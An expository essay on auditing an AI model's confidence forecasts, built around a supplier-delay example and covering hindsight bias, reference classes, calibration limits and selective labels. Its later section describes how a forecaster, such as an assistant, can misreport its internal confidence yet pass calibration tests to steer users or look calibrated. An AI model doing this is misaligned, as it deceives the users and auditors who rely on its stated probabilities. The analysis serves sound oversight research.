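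Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across six versions of the experiment, each of the 24 outcomes seemed more likely to the people who had read that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Asking people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely. In a third, participants guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points.

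On average, reading about an outcome roughly doubled the odds readers gave it. If the auditor in the supplier case had a bias of that size, evidence that supports a 65% chance of a delay would seem to support about 49%. The assistant's 87% would then look 38 points too high instead of 22.

Knowing the outcome also changes which details seem important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who didn't know the result. Similarly, a shared byline on two supplier reports may look like an obvious warning once the truck has arrived on time.

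Learning an outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The company therefore couldn't rely on its staff to remember how likely a delay had seemed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports the same effect, both when the same people made judgments before and after learning the outcome and in comparisons between separate people.

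The most direct protection against hindsight is to have someone estimate and record the supported probability before they learn the outcome. The case file can also reveal the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined patient cases that researchers had reconstructed to test AI agents, looking for information that was there only because someone already knew the diagnosis. It found none in the simulated laboratory results, but replacing revealing words with placeholders gave text-based judges a new cue. If the company blacks out part of a supplier report, the gap may similarly show the assessor where to look.

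### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems. Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision by how it turned out even when they know the risks. Baron and Hershey tested for it by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

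Twenty students each rated 15 medical cases, including matched pairs that differed only in the outcome. Across the pairs, successes scored 0.70 points higher on average. The success got the higher rating in 44.3% of comparisons, the failure did in 9.3%, and the rest were tied. This design probably understates the effect, because many participants remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who said it shouldn't also rated successes higher, at 1.71 compared with 0.96. A survey of more than 2,000 people, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), found averages of 1.66 and 0.88. Its materials apparently gave the successful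 operation an 8% risk of death and the fatal one a 2% risk, in which case people rated the safer decision lower.

In the supplier forecast, an auditor can calculate the supported probability correctly and still judge the assistant too harshly because the company paid for a standby it didn't need. It helps to set the acceptable gap between stated confidence and supported probability before anyone mentions how the delivery turned out.

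### Hindsight in AI judges

A company could also ask a language model to assess the reports. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

Newer models gave different results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of an outcome from the situation alone, and again after being told that it had happened and instructed to set that knowledge aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities the second time, whereas people tend to give higher ones. The drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points,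 depending on the model and setting.

Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting were 0.85 points higher. Jhang couldn't determine why the models' estimates fell, but notes that the models may have seen the situations in training, since the set is public. The models may have overcorrected, which would also distort an audit, though less than the human bias would.

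Jhang didn't test for outcome bias. A model that accurately estimates probabilities after learning the outcome might still rate a decision more harshly when it ended badly, as Baron and Hershey's students did. The simplest precaution is to leave the outcome out of the prompt, just as one would withhold it from a person.

### Auditing only the failures

Even an unbiased auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the company sends only forecasts that failed. Audits normally begin with failures. As Baron and Hershey remark, people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well.

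Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant makes 1,000 forecasts, each giving an 87% chance that a delivery will be late. About 870 of the deliveries are late and 130 are on time. If the company has only the 130 incorrect forecasts audited, the assistant looks badly overconfident, because none of the audited forecasts came true. If the company adds a random tenth of the correct ones, the auditor sees 87 late deliveries among 217, and forecasts of 87% seem to come true only 40% of the time. An auditor who knows these sampling rates can correct for them by counting each audited correct forecast ten times, which brings the number of late deliveries back to 870.

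Selection also invalidates the betting test. Four failed forecasts in a row would normally favor 65% over 87% by about 53 to 1. But if the company picked those four because they had failed, their outcomes were settled before the auditor placed any bets, so those odds don't apply.

The same problem can affect the single supplier forecast. The figure of 2.7 to 1 is correct if the auditor would have examined this forecast whether or not the delivery was late, or if it was the only forecast the assistant made. But the company might instead have picked out one that failed from 20 forecasts the assistant made at 87%. The chance of at least one failure among 20 is about 94% if the real rate of delays is 87%, and almost 100% if it is 65%, so the existence of a failure favors the lower rate by only about 1.07 to 1.

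Auditing only failures also misses most of the badly supported forecasts. If the assistant made 100 forecasts at 87% from one report and two copies of it, about 65 of those deliveries would be late, as predicted, and nobody would have a reason to check the bylines. To find such cases, the company has to send the auditor a random sample of all its forecasts.

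## Choosing comparable decisions and the limits of comparison

The auditor can compare the supplier forecast with a random sample of the assistant's forecasts, but still has to decide which forecasts are comparable. That choice can change the result.

Suppose the calibrated assistant described earlier, whose errors cancel, has made 1,000 forecasts at 87%: 350 from copied reports that supported 65%, and 650 from evidence that supported 99%. The supplier forecast belongs to every group in this table:

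| Group | Forecasts at 87% | Late deliveries | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 1,000 | 871 | 87% |
| Forecasts from copied reports | 350 | 228 | 65% |
| Forecasts about this supplier | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Forecasts about this supplier from copied reports | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The reference class is the set of cases that an auditor treats as comparable. The 87% looks right compared with all 1,000 forecasts, but 22 points too high compared with the 350 from copied reports. The last group, of four forecasts, resembles the disputed forecast most closely but is too small to be useful, because two late deliveries out of four are compatible with a rate of delay anywhere from about 7% to 93%. If the auditor also matched the season, the port and the wording of the reports, the only forecast left would be the disputed one.

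An auditor's verdict on a stated confidence can depend on which decisions it is compared with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects published results on language models too. Moore found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so an auditor who groups an answer with easy questions may reach the opposite verdict from one who groups it with hard questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, so a good record in English is weak evidence that its confidence is reliable in other languages.

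### Two views of individual probability

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) describes the group-to-individual view as one of two ways to make sense of a probability for a single case. On this view, the probability that a delivery will be late is the share of late deliveries in some group it belongs to, which raises the reference class problem. Dawid concludes that this approach can't give an entirely satisfactory account of individual risk.

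The individual-to-group view starts with a probability for each delivery and requires those probabilities to match the frequencies in groups. If the assistant gives 350 deliveries an average probability of 87% of being late and only 65% are late, at least some of its probabilities are wrong. Dawid finds that this approach gives essentially unique individual probabilities, but only relative to a given body of information, and usually nobody can compute them.

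One of his examples uses the same number as the supplier case. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and that the risk differs from woman to woman. Knowing more about her might have justified a different number without making the doctors' estimate wrong for the information they had. The supported probability in the supplier case also depends on the available information.

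### Information hidden by the score

A calibrated score can hide differences between cases that anyone with the full record could see. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give the example of a model that states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, but anyone who checks whether a question involves converting minutes and hours can predict every failure.

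They split a score's average squared error into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + hidden information + mapping error

Outcome noise is the uncertainty that remains after using everything in the record. Hidden information is how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the average squared gap between each score and the fraction of answers with that score that are right.

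If the model had stated 0.9 for every answer, its squared error would have been 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 removes the mapping error of 0.1² = 0.01 and leaves 0.16. All of the remaining error comes from hidden information, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right. On conversion questions, which it always gets wrong, the model is still 80 points overconfident.

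The same split works for the 1,000 delivery forecasts, if the record shows which reports were copies:

| Scores | Outcome noise | Hidden information | Mapping error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 87% for every delivery | 0.086 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.112 |

An ordinary calibration check measures only the mapping error, so it shows no problem with the delivery forecasts. The 0.026 comes from giving the same 87% to forecasts with copied reports and forecasts with much better evidence. Changing the 87% can't reduce it, because both kinds of forecast would change together.

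Dey and colleagues also found hidden information in real scores. They trained predictors to estimate whether each answer was right from the scores and internal activations of four small open models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, these predictors' squared errors were 0.012 to 0.017 lower than those of versions that had to express the same estimates as a function of the score alone. On a set of science questions, the difference was clear for only one of the four models.

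A small adjustment to a score can change many decisions. In one test, recalibration lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the 0.9 threshold for accepting an answer without review. The share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

### Why outcomes can't verify every forecast

Splitting the pool by copied reports exposes one hidden difference, but there may be others. An auditor might hope to test a forecaster so thoroughly that none remain. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved that no finite set of outcomes can do this if cases never repeat. Applied to deliveries, the proof goes roughly as follows:

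1. Imagine a world in which the length of each delay is random. Some test examines the forecasts and outcomes and approves the forecaster 95% of the time.
2. Now imagine that someone draws a delay for every possible delivery in advance, using the same probabilities, and writes them all down. From then on nothing is random.
3. The auditor sees each delivery only once. A delay drawn on the day looks exactly like one drawn in advance, so the data give no hint of which world the auditor is in.
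4. Averaged over all the possible lists of delays, the test must therefore still approve the forecaster 95% of the time. For at least one list, it must do so at least 95% of the time.
5. But with a fixed list, each delivery has only one possible delay. A forecaster that spreads its probability over many delays is wrong about every delivery, and the test usually approves it anyway.

The error in the last step is at least 1/4 for every delivery, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1/2 (the worst possible).

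The proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the chance of seeing exactly the same input twice is zero. It also assumes that the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input and that the outcome is a quantity on a continuous scale, such as hours of delay. The auditor is not allowed to assume anything about how the probabilities vary from case to case. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, no test can verify calibration in every sufficiently large group either.

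Similar reasoning applies to yes-or-no outcomes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) compares a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where, before time began, God picked half the days at random to have rain and the rest to be dry. Nobody could use weather records to tell which world they live in, though the right forecast for tomorrow is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

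Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, calculated how little an auditor can learn about yes-or-no cases that never repeat. Suppose the auditor uses past deliveries to give a range for the probability that a new one will be late. The method must capture the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the pattern of probabilities. If the true probability is actually the same for every delivery, the average width of the range must be at least

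1 − α/(2t)

where α is the allowed failure rate, here 0.1, and t is the probability of a delay or of an on-time arrival, whichever is smaller. (The formula holds when α is smaller than t.) For a true probability of 50%, the range must be at least 90 percentage points wide on average. For 65% the minimum is about 86 points, and for 87% it is about 62. More data don't help, because the number of past deliveries doesn't appear in the formula.

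Repeated cases help. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), ranges can narrow as data accumulate if the number of distinct kinds of case is much smaller than the square of the number of observations. With 1,000 deliveries, there would have to be far fewer than a million kinds. Some kinds will then appear more than once, just as two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. There may be a few thousand kinds if the company describes deliveries only by supplier and port, but probably no two deliveries will match if it includes the full text of the reports.

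The auditor can also assume that similar cases have similar probabilities. Zhao and colleagues warn that such assumptions are usually hard to check and become less useful as the number of details per case grows. The 65% calculated for the supplier forecast relies on one such assumption, that these reports are as reliable as others like them. Those other reports are again a reference class, although an auditor can probably observe many more reports than deliveries by this supplier.

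### Randomised forecasts pass a weaker test

Zhao and colleagues get around their result by making the forecaster random. For each delivery, it draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and issues a forecast of the arrival time that depends on r. Training pushes the forecast to assign probability r to the truck arriving before its actual arrival time. If r is 0.3, the forecast should give a 30% chance of an earlier arrival.

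Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each delivery has a 50% chance of arriving before its forecast's midpoint, as it should. The auditor can check this with one outcome per delivery, by comparing the known value of r with the probability in the forecast.

The test is weaker because the randomness may come entirely from the forecaster. Any particular forecast can be far from the true probabilities, and averaging many of the random forecasts destroys the guarantee. The test requires only that the actual arrival fall at a random point in the forecast. Even a useless forecaster can achieve this by ignoring the reports, spreading each forecast over thousands of years and shifting its centre at random by a similar amount.

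To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues also train the forecaster to be precise, but precision conflicts with individual calibration. When predicting local crime rates, forecasters that put more weight on individual calibration had smaller errors in the worst-served groups but gave vaguer forecasts. When outcomes are very uncertain, the forecasts have to be extremely vague to pass. The method is also designed for quantities, not yes-or-no events, so it wouldn't directly apply to the assistant's 87%.

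### Calibration within many groups

A more modest aim is calibration within many overlapping groups at once, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as multicalibration. The auditor lists groups that a computer can identify from the record, such as forecasts from copied reports, forecasts for a particular port, and forecasts that fall into both groups. If a model's predictions are too high or too low for one group, an algorithm shifts them and checks the other groups again. The assistant in the first table would fail on the copied reports even though it passes overall. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models.

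The groups used in multicalibration have to be large enough to measure, and someone has to think of them or give the algorithm features that define them. Two multicalibrated models can fit the data equally well in every one of these groups and still disagree about many individual cases.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that because each person belongs to many groups, calibration in some of them doesn't establish what that person's score means. Hu is disputing a claim often made in writing on algorithmic fairness, that if a risk score is calibrated within racial groups, a given score means the same thing for people of any race.

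In one example, a white 20-year-old woman named Emily gets a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but this doesn't show which of the three percentages applies to Emily.

Adding more groups doesn't fully answer the objection, since only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, one could form a group from the cases it gets wrong. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make individual predictions more accurate, but argues that it settles what a score means only if it solves the reference class problem. If someone could identify the right class for each person, they could look up the frequency in that class and wouldn't need calibration to interpret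 the score.

Despite the objection, some classes are better than others for an audit. For example, it makes sense to separate copied reports from independent ones because copies add no evidence. An auditor should give a reason like this for each class and choose the classes before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, the auditor could easily find a class that makes 87% look accurate or absurd.

### Reconciling two models

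The company might ask a second model about the same delivery and get 65% instead of 87%. Roth and colleagues propose a procedure for resolving such disagreements, provided that the two sides accept the same data. It doesn't examine the disputed delivery on its own:

1. Find all the deliveries on which the models differ by more than a chosen margin. Separate those where the assistant gives the higher number from those where it gives the lower one.
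2. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the share of deliveries that were late. The averages differ, so at least one must be wrong.
3. Shift the less accurate model's predictions for that group until their average matches the outcomes.
4. Repeat until the models agree on almost all deliveries.

Suppose that for 400 deliveries, the assistant's predicted chance of lateness averages 87% and the other model's averages 65%, and 268 of the deliveries (67%) were late. The procedure lowers the assistant's predictions for these deliveries by 20 points, which reduces its average squared error on them by 0.2² = 0.04.

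The process must end, because squared error can't fall below zero and each correction reduces it by at least a fixed amount. If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases, then for at least one model and one group, the group's share of all cases times the squared gap is at least αε²/8. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many details describe each case.

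Roth and colleagues state that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. If both models count copied reports as independent, both might assign 87% to the supplier. The error would then remain because there would be no disagreement to reconcile.

The disputed forecast may also be one of the few on which the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is in the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models give different probabilities. They say that nothing can be concluded about Kasey's true probability. But because such people are rare, an organisation can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them.

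### Paying people when forecasts are wrong

*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) suggests a way for people to rely on a forecast without knowing whether it is right for them. In the paper's example, Alice is considering a medical product. She would gain $10 if it works and lose $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster puts the chance of success at 50%, so her expected gain is $4.

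Alice then makes a bet with the forecaster in which she pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. She now gains $4 either way, even if the forecast is badly wrong. The forecaster should accept, since the bet is fair at 50%. If the real chance of success is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average, but it makes similar bets with many other people.

Some customers might know more than the forecaster and bet only when its predictions are wrong. Zhao and Ermon therefore have the forecaster adjust its predictions based on past gains and losses. When necessary, it also states a margin of error, which makes the bets less generous. They prove that its average loss per bet then shrinks towards zero, even if customers try to exploit it.

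One experiment used real flight-delay records and simulated passengers to test insurance that an airline priced using its own delay forecasts. Cautious passengers became more willing to fly, which raised both the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to the airline and passengers.

Such a contract could have limited the harm to the company from relying on a bad delivery forecast, but both sides would have had to agree to it beforehand. The payment would have been the same whether the 87% came from careful reasoning or from counting copies, and the contract would not have helped the auditor find out whether the number was wrong.

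### Local audits

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, developed a method for finding groups that nobody had listed in advance. It requires each case's details, outcome and prediction, but no access to the model's internals.

The audit uses one part of the data to form groups of similar cases, called pockets, and a separate part to test them. To form the pockets, it trains a large set of decision trees to predict the outcome. Two cases count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch, so details that help predict the outcome matter more than irrelevant ones. A simpler linear model produces a second set of pockets, which is better for finding errors that follow one strong predictor. Neither method uses the audited model's errors to form the pockets.

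For each pocket, the audit compares the average prediction with the average outcome and calculates a margin of error that allows for the number of pockets tested. In its main applications, it tests only pockets with at least 100 cases in the test data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the predictions must also imply at least 10 cases of each outcome. It reports smaller pockets as untested.

Modenesi and colleagues applied the audit to two scores used in health care. The first came from a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The team converted this score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient has and used synthetic data based on real records. The second was APACHE IVa, which predicts deaths among intensive-care patients.

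| Score | Patients | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management, chronic conditions | All | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| | No routine laboratory tests but higher past costs | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| | Most past conditions, with kidney disease | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| APACHE IVa, deaths | All | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| | Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| | Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| | Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |

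The care-management score was almost perfect on average but wrong in all five groups formed by the decision trees. It underestimated illness in the sickest group, which held a third of the records, and overestimated it in the other four. Black patients were more likely than white patients to be in the sickest group, and within it the score underestimated their number of conditions by a further 0.61.

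In the low-risk pocket, which contained half the patients, APACHE IVa predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. The evidence for an error among ventilated patients is weaker and would not pass a stricter test that Modenesi and colleagues recommend for data grouped by hospital. They couldn't test a pocket of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than a fifth of them.

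Many AI forecasts share causes of error, as cases from the same hospital often do. A strike at one port could delay 30 deliveries, and an auditor who counted them as 30 independent failures would overstate the evidence against the assistant. Dey and colleagues face a similar problem in their audit because a model may give several answers to the same prompt. They average the errors within each prompt and compare only different prompts. Otherwise, they might reject a well-calibrated score because several answers repeated one mistake.

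A local audit of the assistant would need a record of which reports were copies, because the auditor cannot separate forecasts by a detail that nobody saved. Even with that record, the audit might miss the problem. In simulations, the method of Modenesi and colleagues did worse than some alternatives when the error depended on a detail unrelated to the outcome. Copying could be such a detail if copied reports predict on-time arrivals as often as delays. The audit would also have little data. If the auditor reserved 30% of the 1,000 forecasts for testing, as Modenesi and colleagues do, the test data could support at most three pockets of 100 cases.

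A group of comparable decisions can pass the audit even if it contains errors that cancel out, and a failure doesn't prove that any particular forecast in the group was wrong. Modenesi and colleagues offer no guarantee for individual cases, but they suggest using failed groups to decide which new cases a person should review.

### Missing outcomes

All these comparisons need outcomes, but sometimes the decision prevents anyone from observing them. Booking a standby still lets the company see when the original delivery arrives. If it had cancelled the order instead, it would never have learned whether the supplier would have been late.

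Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid a loan. An evaluation on the available data measures errors only for people who received loans. Similarly, judges can't observe whether someone they kept in jail before trial would have committed a crime if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that in medicine, estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only some patients have the examination that would settle the diagnosis.

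Suppose the company receives 1,000 forecasts that each give an order an 87% chance of arriving late, and it cancels the 500 orders that its buyers consider riskiest. Of the 500 it keeps, 400 (80%) arrive late, so the assistant looks overconfident. But if 470 of the cancelled orders would also have been late, the true share is 87% and the assistant is perfectly calibrated on these forecasts. Without further assumptions, the auditor knows only that between 0 and 500 of the cancelled orders would have been late, so the overall share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

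An auditor can narrow this range by assuming that cancelled and kept orders with the same recorded details were equally likely to be late. If the company kept one in five orders through a busy port, each kept order can count as five. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, the data may support only a range of answers. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that the recorded information explains which cases were kept and that every kind of case had some chance of being kept. The first assumption fails if, for example, a buyer cancelled orders because of a phone call that nobody logged.

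It also matters whether the missing outcome exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from those that never come about. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later examination might reveal which, but a cancelled delivery has no arrival time. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) used experts' judgments of how neurological patients would have fared when treatment decisions had made the outcomes unobservable. An auditor could ask logistics experts about the cancelled deliveries, but their estimates might contain the same mistakes as the assistant's.

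A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the supplier hears that the company has booked a standby, it may hurry to avoid losing the contract. An on-time arrival would then be weaker evidence against the 87%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies both problems together and warns against learning only from accepted cases.

The company can avoid part of the problem by choosing a few orders at random and keeping them whatever the assistant predicts. Their outcomes would give an unbiased estimate for all orders. The company may accept an occasional late delivery to get that estimate, but a hospital couldn't withhold or continue treatment at random just to check a forecast.

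## How a forecaster can pass calibration tests and misreport single cases

The calibrated assistant described earlier averaged over unlike cases without noticing. A forecaster can also do this knowingly. Suppose an assistant's internal confidence is 90% in half its cases and 50% in the other half, and both figures are right, but it states 70% every time. Of 1,000 forecasts, about 450 of the 500 in the 90% group come true, and about 250 of the 500 in the 50% group. The total is about 700, so the stated 70% is perfectly calibrated even though every report differs from the assistant's internal confidence by 20 points.

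The Brier score does register the difference:

| Reports | Score where 90% is right | Score where 50% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 70% every time | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The extra loss is 0.2² = 0.04 in both groups.

Now take a user who gains $4 if the forecast event happens and loses $6 if it doesn't. Acting pays when the probability is above 60%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the user acts only on the 90% cases, which earn $3 each on average, or $1.50 per case over the whole set. If the forecaster reports 70% for every case, the user also acts on the 50% cases, which lose $1 each on average, and the average over the whole set falls to $1. A vendor that charges for each case the user acts on earns twice as much from the 70% reports as from the honest ones.

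The user would struggle to notice the misreporting. Acting on the 70% forecasts earns $1 a case and ignoring them earns nothing, so trusting the assistant looks like a good policy. Jain and Perchet (2026) prove a general version of this in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. Someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast could not have done better in the long run by taking any other fixed action each time that forecast was given.

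### What an informed forecaster can report

In Jain and Perchet's model, first presented in 2024, a sender knows the correct probability in every round, while a receiver sees only forecasts and outcomes. If past forecasts have matched the observed frequencies closely enough, the receiver believes the next one. Otherwise the sender incurs a penalty, which is large enough that failing the test often is not worthwhile. The process that generates the outcomes must be stable, so that long-run frequencies converge.

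Under these conditions, a long-run pattern of reports can pass the test only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest reports, and the forecaster can achieve any such contraction that uses a finite number of different reports. Suppose the honest probability of each case is written on a card. The forecaster may sort the cards into piles in any way, even by tossing coins, but must report the pile's average for every case in it. The reports then lie closer together than the honest probabilities ("contraction") and have the same overall average ("mean-preserving").

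The 90% and 50% cards allow these reports, among others:

| Reports | Piles |
|---|---|
| 90% in half the cases, 50% in half | Honest sorting |
| 80% in half, 60% in half | Each pile has three quarters of its cards from one group and a quarter from the other |
| 80% in two thirds, 50% in one third | All the 90% cards and a third of the 50% cards go into one pile |
| 70% in all | One pile |

The third pattern would suit a vendor whose customer acts only on reports of 80% or more, because it raises the share of cases the customer acts on from a half to two thirds. No pattern can include regular reports of 95%, because no pile of these cards has an average that high.

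Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform whose honest forecasts would be 5% or 95%. The platform gains when vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, but it also wants a reputation for precision. For some weightings of these two aims, the best policy that remains calibrated is to state only 15% or 85%. When the honest forecast is 5%, the platform states 15% eight times in nine and 85% one time in nine. It passes the calibration test even though one in nine of its reports on these cases is 80 points too high.

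Calibration does limit how common large errors can be. If forecasts at 87% come true 87% of the time, the share whose right probability was *b* or less can't exceed 0.13/(1 − *b*). For *b* = 65%, the limit is 37%. A forecaster that is perfectly calibrated at 87% could therefore have an internal confidence of only 65% in more than a third of those forecasts, as in the supplier forecast.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the right probabilities at the start. Tang and Fang (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, give an algorithm that learns from past data how to serve the forecaster's interests while keeping its predictions calibrated for the decisions that users make. With one user, it does as well as a forecaster who knew the underlying distribution from the start. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a forecaster who is allowed a small calibration error and can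 also use it to steer the user.

A user who learns from experience instead of using the calibration test may be worse protected. In one of Jain and Perchet's games, the receiver responds to each forecast by favoring the action that has worked best so far after that forecast. The sender reports honestly for half the game, then swaps the "high" and "low" forecasts. Because the receiver's running totals adjust slowly, the sender's average payoff rises to about 2.5, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

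### When honesty looks worse

Over a limited number of cases, a forecaster may have a reason to misreport its confidence to look calibrated. Suppose an assistant has made nine forecasts at 80% and seven came true. Its internal confidence in the next case is 99%. If it states 80% anyway, it will very probably end up with eight right out of ten, which exactly matches the 80% it stated.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a setting in which an honest forecaster's measured distance from calibration over T events grows at least in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who misreports a tumor risk to improve a calibration score. The paper's goal is a measure for which honest reports always have the lowest expected error. Squared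 error has that property, but it can't by itself distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) argues for testing expertise with the Brier score instead of the calibration score. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score, which is the mapping error described earlier, and the refinement score, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts unlike cases into separate groups. In the first example, the calibration score is zero with or without pooling, but pooling worsens the refinement score from 0.17 to 0.21, and recalibration can't undo that.

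An auditor can't interpret a score of 0.21, though, without knowing that 0.17 was possible. Foster and Vohra (2011), in their survey *Calibration*, explain that the lowest achievable logarithmic score also depends on the unknown process that produces the outcomes. Proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone. Even a comparison can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts whose ranking by refinement changes when another proper rule replaces the Brier score.

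### A forecaster that knows nothing

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If Nature can predict each forecast, it can make the forecaster fail the test by causing the event whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. The forecaster can defeat this strategy by randomizing its forecasts, so that Nature can't reliably predict the next one.

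A later, simpler version of the strategy works roughly like this. An assistant states the chance that a delivery will be late, using only multiples of 10% and never reading a report. It has said 60% twenty times, and 14 of those deliveries were late, two too many. It has also said 70% twenty times, and 12 were late, two too few. For the next delivery, it tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%. A late delivery would improve the record at 70%, and a punctual one would improve the record at 60%. The outcome can't depend on the toss, so it can't reliably damage the record. If the two errors differ in size, the assistant uses a weighted coin.

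Such a pair of neighboring numbers always exists unless the events forecast at some number have happened exactly that often. Any error at 0% means the events happened too often, and any error at 100% means they happened too rarely, so the direction of the error must change somewhere in between.

The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey is less direct, but it explains why the result extends to other tests:

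1. The forecaster may state only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Its penalty is the calibration score after a fixed number of rounds.
2. Suppose that Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out the probability of each event and round it to the nearest permitted number. In a long game, its expected penalty would be at most 1/k.
3. By the minimax theorem for games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, the forecaster then has a random strategy that guarantees the same limit without the announcement.

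Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, in general, the calibration error of the best such strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Quadrupling the number of forecasts therefore halves the error.

Adding more checks catches some bad forecasts but doesn't solve the problem. If outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, a constant forecast of 50% passes overall and in odd and even rounds separately, but fails in the rounds that follow two zeros. However, Foster and Vohra's survey reports a theorem that an uninformed forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could run, simultaneously.

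Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that has a fixed number of rounds and rarely rejects a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The proof again uses a minimax argument. Whatever random plan Nature announced, the forecaster could state that plan's probabilities, and the test would rarely reject them.

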